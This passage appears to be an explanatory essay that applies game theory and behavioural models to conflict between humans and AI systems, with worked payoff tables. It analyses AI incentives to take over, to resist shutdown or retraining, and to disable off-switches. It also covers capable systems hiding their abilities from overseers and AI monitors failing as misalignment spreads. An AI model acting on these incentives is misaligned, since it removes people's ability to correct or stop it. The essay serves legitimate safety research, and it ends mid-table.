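# Predicting conflict between humans and AI with behavioural game models

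## Human-AI conflict as a game, and the assumption of perfect play

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses. Much of the early work dealt with bargaining between states that might otherwise fight, as Goeree, Holt and Palfrey recall in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (2018). AI safety researchers have since used game theory to study conflict between an advanced AI system and the people responsible for it. Most of this work assumes that both sides choose without error and correctly foresee what the other will do, but people in experiments do neither reliably. Behavioural game theory, which fits its models to observed play, offers replacements for that assumption, and researchers can try to fit the same models to AI systems.

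Conflict here means that humans shut down, retrain or contain an AI system that would resist, or that the system acts to end human control. Neither requires violence. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) says an AI confronts humans whenever it makes sure that they can't stop it, even if it only disables an off-switch. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, writes more narrowly about large-scale, violent and sustained fighting. Under the broader definition used here, either side can start the conflict, and each has a reason to worry that the other will.

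A player in a game is anything that selects among actions, and its payoffs are numbers that represent how strongly its selections favour one outcome over another. An AI system can therefore be treated as a player whether or not it has a mind.

### A householder and a burglar

The economist Thomas Schelling had an example that illustrates the problem he studied in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958). A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun, and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But she may think he is about to shoot, he may think that she thinks so, and each one's fear adds to the other's.

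The table puts illustrative numbers (not Schelling's) on this. The householder's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Burglar holds fire | Burglar shoots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Householder holds fire** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **Householder shoots** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

A best response is the action that pays a player most, given what that player expects the other to do. If the householder expects the burglar to hold fire, her best response is to hold fire too (0 against −1). If she expects him to shoot, she does better to shoot (−6 against −10). The same goes for him. So there are two combinations from which neither gains by changing alone: both hold fire, or both shoot. Game theorists call such a combination a Nash equilibrium, and they call a game with this pattern an assurance game or stag hunt. (There is also an equilibrium in which both choose at random, with an 80% chance of holding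 fire. Analysts often leave it aside.)

The players' trust in each other determines which of the two equilibria they reach, and the payoffs in the table determine how much trust they need to hold fire. Let *q* be the householder's estimate of the chance that the burglar holds fire. Holding fire gives her −10(1 − *q*) on average, and shooting gives her −*q* − 6(1 − *q*). Holding fire is better only if *q* is above 0.8, so she does better to shoot even if she is 75% confident that he will hold fire.

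Changing one payoff turns this game into the prisoner's dilemma. If each would rather shoot than let the other go, shooting someone who holds fire gives a payoff of 1 instead of −1. Shooting is then a dominant action, meaning that it is better whatever the other does. Trust no longer helps, because even a householder certain that the burglar would hold fire would shoot. In the only equilibrium, both shoot and get −6, though both would prefer the 0 they would get if both held fire.

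In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) borrows two terms for the difference. "Greed" is what a player gains by attacking a peaceful opponent, and "fear" is what a player loses by staying peaceful against an attacker. Fear is 4 in both versions of the burglar story, but greed is −1 in the assurance game and 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. When only fear drives the conflict, the outcome depends a good deal on what each side believes about the other, and therefore on how well each side thinks.

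The prisoner's dilemma began as a challenge to the assumption of perfect play. According to Goeree and colleagues, two researchers at the RAND Corporation devised the payoffs in 1950, on the day they heard about John Nash's equilibrium theorem, and had two people play the game more than a hundred times. They wanted to show that mutual defection was unlikely under repeated play. Nash later made the fair and still relevant point that the theory for a game played once might not apply to a repeated game.

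### Three departures from perfect play

*Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) divides perfect play into two assumptions. Each player takes the best action given their beliefs, and their beliefs about the other players are correct. The second assumption is much harder to defend. Players can acquire correct beliefs through experience, and behaviour in familiar games does tend to settle at an equilibrium. Without that experience, they have to reason their way to correct beliefs, which requires each to know that the others will follow the same logic. Crawford and colleagues consider this doubtful even where the stakes are high and the participants hire consultants.

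A first serious confrontation between humans and an AI system would have no close precedent, so the argument from experience is weak for the case people most want to predict. Holt (2026), in *Stochastic game theory*, matches models of introspection to games that people play once, and equilibrium models to behaviour that has settled down. Smaller disputes, such as whether a system goes along with retraining, might recur often enough for learning to matter, which is a reason to keep equilibrium models available.

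In 1955, Herbert Simon argued for a theory of choice that fits the information and computing capacity that organisms really have. This idea is called bounded rationality, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* applies the term to a wide range of departures from perfect rationality. Two matter most in a game: players make errors in choosing, and they reason only shallowly about the other side. Players may also have different payoffs from those the analyst wrote down, which can look like bounded rationality but is not. Although all three can lead to the same violent act, Camerer and Ho (2015), in *Behavioral Game Theory Experiments and Modeling*, also treat them separately, with a family of models for each.

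The first way players can fall short of perfect play is by making errors. The burglar means to hold fire, but he is nervous, and there is a one in four chance that he shoots anyway. The householder knows this. Holding fire now gives her −2.5 on average and shooting gives her −2.25, so she deliberately shoots. The burglar can work that out, so he shoots on purpose too. A 25% chance of an accidental shot therefore makes it certain that both shoot, whereas at 10% the peaceful equilibrium survives. Goeree and colleagues explain that noise that would be harmless in a decision made alone can shift everyone's behaviour when players' payoffs depend on each other's choices. Quantal response equilibrium, the standard model of such errors, assumes that players make a mistake less often the more it would reduce their payoff, and that everyone correctly allows for everyone else's mistakes.

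Players who reason shallowly can depart from perfect play without making any error in carrying out their choices. Suppose the householder gives no thought to what the burglar wants and assumes he is equally likely to shoot or hold fire. Her expected payoff is then −5 from holding fire and −3.5 from shooting. She shoots, which is the right choice given her belief, but the belief is too crude. If the burglar thinks the same way, both shoot. This is one of the game's two Nash equilibria, so an onlooker who saw only the outcome might credit them with equilibrium reasoning that neither had done. Crawford and colleagues find that shallow thinkers often do what equilibrium predicts in simple games but deviate from it in systematic ways in more complex ones.

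A player can also seem to make an error because the analyst has her payoffs wrong. Perhaps the householder would find it terrible to kill anyone, and the −1 in the table should have been −30. She then does best to hold fire as long as she thinks there is at least a 12% chance that the burglar will too. An analyst who still uses −1 will record an error when she holds fire in front of a visibly shaking burglar. The ultimatum game is a well-known experimental example. One person proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People regularly reject unfair splits even though accepting would give them more money, presumably because many of them also care about fairness.

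For AI systems, the payoffs may be the largest unknown of the three. In Saklakov's model, an aligned system differs from a misaligned one only in how much it loses by confronting humans, which is part of its payoffs.

Choice data alone may not separate these explanations. Goeree and colleagues point out that apparent noise can come from bounded rationality or from influences on payoffs that the analyst doesn't observe, and that economists more often read it the second way. The two readings often give identical choice frequencies. They may still need different remedies, since more time to think might prevent a mistake but wouldn't change a stable preference. Errors and shallow reasoning are easier to tell apart. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) separates them in language models using temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words.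 Raising the temperature spreads a model's choices more widely around a single depth of reasoning, but it can't reproduce the different depths to which people in a human population reason.

### From the causes of war to AI

The assumption of perfect play came into this subject from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) set aside irrational leaders, and leaders who benefit from wars while others suffer the harm, to ask why rational leaders would ever fight. War destroys lives and resources, so both sides would have been better off agreeing beforehand to whatever settlement it ends in.

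His example is two parties who must divide $100. Either can start a fight that costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, suppose the stake is 1, side A wins a war with probability *p*, and war costs the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. If neither side likes gambling for its own sake, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Such a share always exists because the costs are positive.

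Fearon accepts three reasons why rational leaders might fail to reach a peaceful agreement. They may have private information about their strength or resolve, and a reason to lie about it. They may be unable to commit to an agreement, because one side would break it later and the other knows this. Or the thing in dispute may be impossible to divide, which he finds less convincing because side payments can usually compensate the side that gives it up.

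In the first case, the parties cannot reach a settlement because they disagree about who would win. If both parties to the $100 dispute are sure of victory, each values fighting at $80, and no split can satisfy both. But Fearon restricts what may cause the disagreement, because two rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate. If they differ only because the problem is complicated and one handles complexity better, he calls the explanation "entirely plausible" but treats it as bounded rationality, which is outside his subject.

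Later work in this tradition left open whether conflict requires imperfect play. Schelling had asked whether two rational players could fall victim to their expectations of each other; Fearon notes that Robert Powell later argued that no such spiral exists between rational adversaries. If Powell is right, the burglar story needs imperfect players, or at least players who suspect each other of being imperfect. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is close to explaining why a coin landed heads. That randomness comes from uncertainty and doesn't require anyone to choose badly.

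Goldstein applied Fearon's framework to AI. He considers systems that have goals in conflict with human goals, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. Far more powerful systems would have no need to bargain with people. He expects information failures because nobody knows how to turn a benchmark score into a chance of victory, humans and AI have never fought a war, and trained systems are hard to interpret.

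He expects commitment problems because AI capabilities keep growing. Humans can't count on a stronger AI to keep a bargain that a weaker one made, so they have a reason to act early, and the AI can foresee this and strike first. Even an off-switch raises this problem, because a system that agrees to have one agrees to become weaker.

Goldstein's remaining worry is how far a war would escalate. Human enemies sometimes limit a war at what Schelling called focal points, which are conspicuous limits such as a river or the ban on poison gas. An AI may have no cities or civilians that humans could spare in return. Goldstein models the choice between limited and total war as an assurance game. Each side gets 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if neither does. If only one shows restraint, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is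 more likely than not to do the same.

Goldstein assumes that both sides will mostly act rationally, and he describes the result as a worst-case analysis because war may come even if both play their optimal strategies. But his analysis doesn't show that mistakes can only make things worse. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, the players can reach peace only by mistake.

Goldstein's argument also relies on imperfect players more than the assumption of perfect play suggests. He expects many humans to assume that AI systems will always be docile, and so to put their own chance of victory at 1. He also expects humans and AIs to interpret the same data differently. Neither is a rationalist explanation by Fearon's standard. One reader of the forum version of Goldstein's introduction had a more basic objection, that AI might be less like a rival and more like a hurricane, which nobody can negotiate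 with. If so, better models of players won't help, because the AI isn't a player.

Clifton's agenda, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, is mainly about conflict among powerful AI systems and the people who use them. Clifton warns that such systems, or their operators, may not behave like rational agents, particularly where humans stay in the loop or where training has produced a messy set of rules of thumb. In the section on behavioural game theory, he proposes experiments on humans facing AIs to find out when people believe an AI's commitments and how much their behaviour changes as the stakes rise. People usually assume that their opponents think less deeply than they do, and Clifton asks whether this still holds when the opponent is a computer they believe to be highly intelligent. He also asks whether answers collected now will stay valid as people get used to such machines.

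These were research questions, and Clifton did not solve a human-AI conflict game with a behavioural model. The field is still at an early stage. In *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (October 2026), Zhao, Jain and Subramanian offered what they call an initial answer to whether one can predict games that mix people and AI agents at all.

It is therefore unclear how much of the standard picture depends on perfect play. Some of it should hold even when the parties reason badly. Fearon's bargain, for example, exists because fighting is costly, although parties who reason badly may well fail to find it. Other conclusions could reverse. A peaceful equilibrium could disappear, for instance, because each side knows how easily the other makes mistakes. Where perfect play predicts an attack with certainty, a behavioural model may give only a probability, and it then matters how high that probability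 is and what would lower it.

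## Writing down the confrontation and solving it for perfect players

To treat a confrontation as a game, an analyst has to name the players, list what each can do, and give each a payoff for every combination of actions. Two recent models describe a confrontation between humans and an AI system this way. Their conclusions about perfect players are pessimistic, but they depend on a few assumptions that an analyst could reasonably change.

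### Attack or ignore

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, offer what they believe is the first formal game between humans and human-level AI. Peter Salib is a law professor, and Simon Goldstein is the philosopher who applied Fearon's account of war to AI. They consider a moderately powerful system with goals its owner didn't intend. It has some chance of escaping human control, but an all-out fight would be risky for it.

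Under present law, such a system is its developer's property, so the developer may delete or retrain it, and courts and police would support the developer. The developer has a commercial reason to do so, because a system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth far less than a replacement that overlaps by 80%. The system has a reason to resist, because deletion or retraining would prevent it from achieving its current goals.

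Each side either attacks or ignores the other. An attack is anything that keeps the other side from pursuing its goals, so human attacks include shutting down or retraining the AI. Salib and Goldstein assume that an attacker will try to disable the other side permanently, since an incomplete attack invites retaliation. The humans' payoff comes first in each cell.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
| --- | --- | --- |
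| **Humans attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

If the AI ignores them, humans get 5000 by attacking and 3000 by ignoring. If the AI attacks, they get 1000 by attacking and 0 by ignoring. Attacking is better either way, and the same is true for the AI, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. In its only equilibrium, both sides attack and get 1000 each, although they would get 3000 each if both ignored. In Clifton's terms, greed is 2000 and fear is 1000.

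Salib and Goldstein defend the payoffs by assuming that a successful attacker gains resources the loser would have used, that fighting destroys part of what is at stake, that attacking is better than being attacked and having to defend, and that two attacks destroy more than one does.

These four assumptions are plausible, but they don't imply a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a one-sided attack did so much damage that the attacker ended up with 2500 instead of 5000. All four assumptions would still hold, but each side would prefer peace if it expected the other to keep the peace, which makes this an assurance game. A prisoner's dilemma also requires that victory leaves the attacker better off than peaceful coexistence would. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other analysts might choose a different game, and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. Choosing the hardest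 case is a sensible way to test a remedy, but it doesn't show that humans and AI will face a prisoner's dilemma.

### Changing the payoffs with legal rights

As a remedy, they propose giving AI systems rights. They argue that threatening a system with punishment would do little, because it already expects humans to shut it down.

They start with basic negative rights for the AI, such as a right against being deleted or against having its goals changed without its consent. Humans could still make the AI spend nearly all its time working for them. Humans now choose whether to exploit or ignore the AI, and the AI chooses whether to attack or obey.

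| | AI attacks | AI obeys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Humans exploit** | 1000, 1000 | 3500, 1500 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

An exploited AI does better to obey (1500) than to attack (1000), and humans do better to exploit an obedient AI (3500) than to ignore it (3000). So in the only equilibrium, humans exploit the AI and it obeys. This avoids a war, but if humans were kinder and ignored the AI, it would do better to attack them.

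This peace also depends on the exact payoffs. The rights work by moving value from humans to the AI in the case where humans act aggressively and the AI doesn't. The AI needs more than 1000 to obey, and humans need more than 3000 to prefer this outcome to ignoring the AI, so there must be more than 4000 to divide. The original payoffs provide 5000. Salib and Goldstein show that if a one-sided attack brings only 3999, the game without rights is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no division works. They also doubt that an AI would believe a promise of rights. Every concession takes something from humans, so they would always have a reason to take the rights back, especially if they expected the AI to become stronger.

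They therefore prefer contract rights. The AI would also need property rights, to keep what it earns, and tort rights, to sue people who damage it. Without these protections, a buyer could threaten the AI into accepting an offer. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But courts could enforce many small contracts, such as one in which humans supply computing power and the AI designs a vaccine.

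Without courts, each of these trades is a small prisoner's dilemma. Both sides get 3 if both deliver, but a side that takes the goods without paying gets 5. With courts, a cheat has to pay damages and ends up with 2, so honest trade is the best choice. Each trade brings far less than an attack, but trade can be repeated, while an attack ends the relationship. After 1,667 trades each side has 5,001, slightly more than an attack would have brought.

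| | AI attacks | AI trades |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Humans attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **Humans trade** | 0, 5000 | over 5000, over 5000 |

Attacking no longer dominates, but mutual attack is still an equilibrium, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that contract rights have produced an assurance game. They expect rational players to choose peace because its payoffs are much higher. They also appeal to risk dominance, a criterion that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed for choosing between two equilibria. When both sides have the same payoffs, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action has the higher expected payoff for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either action.

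With the table's payoffs, peace passes this test and is risk-dominant only if it is worth more than 6,000 to each side, which takes more than 2,000 trades. This is because, against an opponent who attacks half the time, attacking yields 3,000 on average and trading yields half of what peace is worth. At 1,667 trades, a player should hold back only if it is 99.9% sure that the other will too. If peace is worth 10,000, being 17% sure is enough. These figures are calculated from the table and don't appear in the article. In the appendix's three-round example, peace yields 12, a one-sided attack 10 and mutual attack 2. Attacking and cooperating therefore both average 6, so the test is a tie, although Salib and Goldstein call peace the unique risk-dominant equilibrium.

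Impatience causes a bigger problem. Salib and Goldstein leave it out of the model and write that including it would generally just mean more trades are needed. This is true only for extremely patient players. If each trade is worth a fraction *δ* of the one before, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), which is more than 5000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. At 0.999 it is worth 3000, so no number of trades is enough. Salib and Goldstein also point out that the players mustn't know in advance which trade will be the last.

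Finally, humans need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think humans may have it for longer than people expect, because of comparative advantage. Even if AI does every job better than humans, its time may be so valuable that it gains by leaving some jobs to them.

Mohseni (2026) replies in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that this isn't enough. In Mohseni's bargaining model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources, and *θ* is the fraction of its full productivity that the AI would keep without human help. An AI that doesn't care about humans will give up at most a share of 1 − *θ*, because beyond that it does better alone. If it would keep 70% of its productivity alone, humans can get at most 30%. If they need 40% to be as well off as before AI, trade can't provide that.

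The AI's overall capability cancels out of this condition, which depends instead on how much the AI relies on people. Humans can also get better terms if they can make a breakdown in relations damaging to the AI. Mohseni raises the possibility, easy to miss in a model of war and peace, that both sides may prefer a peaceful bargain to a fight even if the bargain leaves humans worse off than if AI had never existed.

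### What a takeover is worth to the AI

Saklakov derives the AI's payoff for attacking from the rewards it can expect, rather than assigning the payoff directly. Time passes in steps, and the AI receives a reward *r* for each step in which it operates. It values a reward one step later γ times as much as a reward now, with γ below 1, so a γ close to 1 describes a patient system. While humans are in control, they shut the AI down with probability *p* at each step, and after that it receives nothing.

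The chance that the AI is still running after *t* steps is (1 − *p*)<sup>*t*</sup>. If it cooperates for as long as humans let it run, its expected total is

*V*<sub>cooperate</sub> = *r* + γ(1 − *p*)*r* + γ²(1 − *p*)²*r* + … = *r* / (1 − γ(1 − *p*)).

If it takes over now, it pays a one-time cost *C* and misses this step's reward, but it never faces shutdown again:

*V*<sub>confront</sub> = −*C* + γ*r* + γ²*r* + … = −*C* + γ*r* / (1 − γ).

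The confrontation incentive, Δ, is *V*<sub>confront</sub> − *V*<sub>cooperate</sub>. With γ = 0.99, *p* = 0.01 and *r* = 1, cooperating is worth 50.25 and confronting is worth 99 − *C*, so the AI gains from a takeover if its cost, *C*, is below 48.75. Saklakov calls this threshold the critical cost, *C*\*. A patient system would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to remove a 1% risk of shutdown at each step, because that risk roughly halves the value of its future.

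Less patient systems have a much weaker incentive to take over. With γ = 0.9 the critical cost is only 3.74, even though Saklakov raises the risk to 10% per step. With γ = 0.5 and a 50% risk, the critical cost is below zero, so the AI wouldn't take over even at zero cost, because it would lose a reward now to protect future rewards it hardly values.

Saklakov also makes the broader claim that a misaligned AI will almost always have a positive incentive to confront. He bases this on Turner and colleagues' theorem that for most reward functions the best policy avoids states, such as shutdown, that cut off future options. But a system can have a reason to avoid shutdown and still stand to lose more than it gains from the available way of avoiding it. In one of Saklakov's own examples, a very patient system facing a takeover cost of 50 has a negative incentive to confront.

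His formulas also assume that a takeover always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability *s* and that humans shut the system down if it fails. With γ = 0.99 and *p* = 0.01, confronting is then worth 99*s* − *C*. Even with *C* = 0, an attempt is worthwhile only if *s* is at least 51%, and with *C* = 10 it must be at least 61%. These numbers aren't in the paper but follow from its formulas. They matter most for the moderately powerful systems that Salib and Goldstein have in mind.

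Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, objects that *p*, *C* and *r* wouldn't stay constant. An AI could cooperate with humans while gradually building industry in space that didn't depend on them. The risk of shutdown would fall as the AI became more independent, and an early fight would be especially damaging to the AI because it would still need factories on Earth. Potapov argues, without working out an example, that this could make Δ negative.

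A rough calculation with Saklakov's formulas gives a smaller effect. If the 1% risk disappears after 50 steps, cooperating is worth 68.5 instead of 50.25, and the critical cost falls from 48.75 to 30.5. The incentive to fight early weakens but remains, although a higher cost of doing so might remove it. Humans would still end up unable to stop the system, which is what Saklakov means by confrontation. If they expected this, they might have a reason to act before the system became independent.

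### Trust or preempt

So far, Saklakov's model represents the human side only as a probability. He then makes the human authority a player that can either trust the AI and let it run or preempt by trying to shut it down. The AI can either cooperate or fight. He describes most of the payoffs in words, again with the human's payoff first.

| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Human trusts** | high, high | very low, *V*<sub>confront</sub> |
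| **Human preempts** | moderate, 0 | low, low |

Saklakov concludes that a peaceful equilibrium can exist if Δ is negative, and that no peace is stable if Δ is zero or more. When Δ is positive, the conclusion follows from his assumptions, because the AI would fight a human who trusted it, so trust and cooperation can't be an equilibrium. He goes too far in calling preemption the human's dominant strategy, because a human who faces a cooperative AI does better to trust it. The human preempts only because the AI is going to fight. In Salib and Goldstein's first game, both sides gain by attacking a peaceful opponent, but here only the AI does.

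Saklakov's claim that trust and cooperation is not an equilibrium is wrong when Δ is exactly zero. The AI then gets the same payoff from cooperating with a trusting human as from fighting one, so it can't gain by switching to fighting. The human can't gain by switching to preemption either, so trust and cooperation is still a Nash equilibrium. It is fragile, though, because if a system under attack does even slightly better by resisting, the smallest chance of preemption is enough to make it fight. Saklakov's phrase "no stable peace" might be a fair description of this.

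There is a more serious problem with what "trust" means. Saklakov calculates Δ with a positive risk of shutdown, and then uses it as the AI's incentive to fight a human who trusts it. He notes that Δ should rise if the AI expects preemption, but he keeps it fixed. If trusting the AI means not shutting it down, *p* should be zero in the top row of the table. Cooperating is then worth *r*/(1 − γ), and the incentive becomes

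Δ = −*C* + γ*r* / (1 − γ) − *r* / (1 − γ) = −*C* − *r*.

This is always negative, because the AI would use resources on a takeover and lose one step's reward to escape a danger that didn't exist. If the AI also does better by resisting preemption than by submitting, the game is an assurance game, however patient the AI is.

That correction makes peace possible, but only if humans keep the risk of shutdown very low for as long as the AI cares about, and the AI believes they will. With γ = 0.99 and a takeover cost of 20, the AI prefers to cooperate only if the risk is below about 0.27% per step. If the takeover cost is 1, the limit is about 0.02%. An authority that keeps a working off-switch and intends to use it when something looks wrong may not be able to promise a risk that low.

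### The test game

Assigning numerical payoffs to the trust-or-preempt game lets us solve it under different assumptions about the players. The payoffs below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. We call the game with these payoffs the test game.

| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Human trusts** | 3, 3 | −7, 1 |
| **Human preempts** | 2, 0 | 1, 0.5 |

The human authority does best if it trusts a system that cooperates. It loses some of the benefit if it shuts down a system that would have cooperated, and more if it shuts down one that resists, while trusting a system that fights is a disaster.

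The AI gets 3 if it cooperates and people let it run. It gets only 1 from a takeover, assuming that fighting would damage things it depends on. If humans preempt, it gets 0 by submitting and 0.5 by resisting, because resistance sometimes works.

Perfect play can lead to either peace or conflict, because the game has two equilibria in which neither side randomises. In the first, the human trusts and the AI cooperates. The human would get 2 instead of 3 by preempting, and the AI would get 1 instead of 3 by fighting. In the second, the human preempts and the AI fights. The human would get −7 instead of 1 by trusting, and the AI would get 0 instead of 0.5 by cooperating.

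The two sides need very different amounts of reassurance. Let *f* be the human's estimate of the chance that the AI fights. Trusting pays 3(1 − *f*) − 7*f* on average, and preempting pays 2(1 − *f*) + *f*. The human does better to preempt if *f* is above 1/9, or about 11%. Now let *q* be the AI's estimate of the chance that the human preempts. Cooperating pays 3(1 − *q*) and fighting pays (1 − *q*) + 0.5*q*, so the AI does better to fight only if *q* is above 0.8. (If the human preempts exactly 80% of the time and the AI fights exactly one time in nine, both are indifferent, and this is a third equilibrium.)

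Conflict is the risk-dominant equilibrium. When the two sides have different payoffs, Harsanyi and Selten's test multiplies what each would lose by abandoning an equilibrium alone, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. The human would lose 1 by abandoning peace and the AI would lose 2, so the product for peace is 2. The human would lose 8 by abandoning conflict and the AI would lose 0.5, so the product for conflict is 4.

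Most of this comes from the human's fear of a takeover. If the −7 were −2, the product for conflict would be 1.5 and peace would be risk-dominant. Risk dominance is a rule for guessing what players will do when they aren't sure of each other. It doesn't follow from perfect play alone, because two perfect players who each knew that the other would keep the peace would have no reason to start a conflict.

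In the test game, the AI's incentive to fight a trusting human is 1 − 3 = −2. That satisfies Saklakov's condition for peace, but a negative incentive only ensures that a peaceful equilibrium exists. The players may still end up in conflict because the human doesn't trust the AI enough.

Multiplying all of one side's payoffs by ten would change none of these results. It would matter only if the players made fewer mistakes when more was at stake.

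### Which game, how many rounds and how many players

Salib and Goldstein say that the exact payoffs in their first game don't matter, only how they compare with one another. This is mostly right for perfect players. In the test game, raising the AI's payoff for a takeover from 1 to 2 leaves both equilibria in place, though the AI now fights if it thinks preemption is more than 67% likely, down from 80%. Raising the payoff to 4 makes fighting dominant, and the peaceful equilibrium disappears. An analyst who assumes that the AI would do better from a takeover than from cooperation has therefore largely determined whether the game predicts conflict.

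Researchers choose different games to model similar situations. According to *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026), Totschnig argued in 2025 that humans and advanced AI might each be able to eliminate the other, and modelled this as an assurance game. Salib and Goldstein also consider two sides that can destroy each other, but start from a prisoner's dilemma. The two models differ on whether each side would gain more from dominating the other than from cooperating.

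The analyst must also decide whether the players meet once or repeatedly. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* includes the objection that a game with one turn each is too simple for relations between humans and AI. Repeated trade can make peace possible where a single encounter would not. But a successful takeover happens only once, so a repeated game suits disputes over retraining better than it suits a takeover.

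If the AI is becoming stronger, repetition also brings back the commitment problem from Goldstein's account of war. Mohseni analyses a game with two periods. After the first, humans can either halt AI development and keep their current terms, or let it continue and bargain again with a more independent AI. They halt if they expect worse terms later, even when both sides could have gained by continuing. A promise from the AI about how it would later share resources would solve this, if anyone could enforce it.

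Humans also need to know how capable the AI has become. Mohseni finds that if humans would halt any system they knew to be highly capable, then every highly capable system may hide its abilities, including an aligned one that values continuing to run. This happens when highly capable systems are fairly rare and the downside of hiding is small compared with the expected benefit of not getting caught. Capability tests would then fail to distinguish the systems humans wanted to halt from the others.

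Having one player on each side is also a simplification. The developer gets the benefit of shutting down a misaligned system, but Salib and Goldstein observe that everyone shares the risk of retaliation. The developer might therefore preempt when the public would rather it didn't.

Salib and Goldstein treat AI systems as a single player, because copies that have the same goals and can coordinate would act as one. If the systems' goals differ, the least peaceful system may matter most. Saklakov conjectures that one AI with an incentive of zero or more could start a conflict that drew in the others.

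Mohseni models a population of AI variants that spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave some resources to humans and misaligned ones leave nothing, so misaligned variants spread unless their expected penalty exceeds what aligned variants give up. Suppose aligned variants leave humans 20% of their resources, monitors catch a misaligned variant 80% of the time, and a caught variant loses half its resources. The expected penalty is 40%, which is more than the 20% that aligned variants give up, so misaligned variants die out while they are rare.

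But if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, fewer of them are reliable as misalignment spreads. With these illustrative numbers, the expected penalty falls below 20% once more than half of the population is misaligned, and the misaligned variants then take over. A game between one human authority and one AI can't produce this tipping point, whatever payoffs the analyst chooses.

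## Players who make errors, modelled by quantal response equilibrium

Players who make no errors can end the test game in either peace or conflict. Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) can be used to calculate how error-prone players can be before the peaceful outcome disappears. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) developed QRE in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* by applying statistical models of individual choice to games.

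### Better responses instead of best responses

The idea behind QRE comes from psychology, where experimenters asked people which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder. People were rarely wrong when the difference was large, but did little better than guessing when it was tiny. QRE assumes that players make errors in the same way when they compare expected payoffs.

The most common version uses the logit formula. If a player has two actions with expected payoffs π<sub>1</sub> and π<sub>2</sub>, the chance that it picks the first is

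P(1) = exp(λπ<sub>1</sub>) / (exp(λπ<sub>1</sub>) + exp(λπ<sub>2</sub>)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(π<sub>1</sub> − π<sub>2</sub>))).

The number λ is the player's precision. At λ = 0 the player picks at random. If one of two actions is better by 1 point, the player picks it 73% of the time at λ = 1, 88% at λ = 2 and 99.3% at λ = 5. As λ grows without limit, the player approaches a best response.

A value of λ is meaningless without its payoff table, because the formula multiplies λ by a payoff difference. If someone divides every payoff by a thousand, they have to multiply λ by a thousand to keep the same predicted behaviour.

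Each player's expected payoffs depend on what the other player is likely to do, which depends in turn on the first player's probabilities. A QRE is a fixed point, meaning a set of probabilities that comes out unchanged when you use it to calculate everyone's expected payoffs and put those into the formula. QRE therefore allows errors in choosing actions but still assumes that players have correct beliefs about the other side. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that at least one QRE always exists, and that under the logit formula the solutions approach Nash equilibria as the errors vanish.

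The unknown probability appears on both sides of the equation, so there is usually no neat formula for it. For a symmetric game with two actions, Goeree and colleagues suggest a spreadsheet in which one column lists candidate probabilities and the next gives the response to each. Any row where the two match is a solution. Larger games need numerical software. *Doing statistical game theory*, a notebook for the game theory package Gambit, works through examples from the 1995 paper.

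The formula can also describe players who make no mistakes. Suppose each action carries a small private bonus or penalty, called a shock, that the other side can't see, and each player picks the action with the highest total payoff. If the shocks are independent draws from an extreme value distribution, the choices follow the logit formula exactly. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, note that every player is then choosing rationally, given what it knows about the other's likely shocks. For an AI system, a shock might be a leftover aim from training that affects one decision and that its overseers don't know about.

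On this reading, λ measures how large the shocks are. At λ = 1, the difference between the shocks to two actions has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, nearly as much as the 2 points the AI loses by fighting a human who trusts it.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Salib and Goldstein's first game is the easier of the two to solve. With payoffs in thousands, let *a* be the chance that the other side attacks. Attacking pays 5 − 4*a* on average and ignoring pays 3 − 3*a*, so attacking is better by 2 − *a*. Both sides are in the same position, and the symmetric QRE satisfies

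*a* = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(2 − *a*))).

The results below, like those for the test game, come from putting the payoff tables into the logit formula, not from a published study.

| λ | Each side attacks | Both attack | Neither attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 66% | 44% | 11% |
| 1 | 77% | 60% | 5% |
| 2 | 90% | 81% | 1% |

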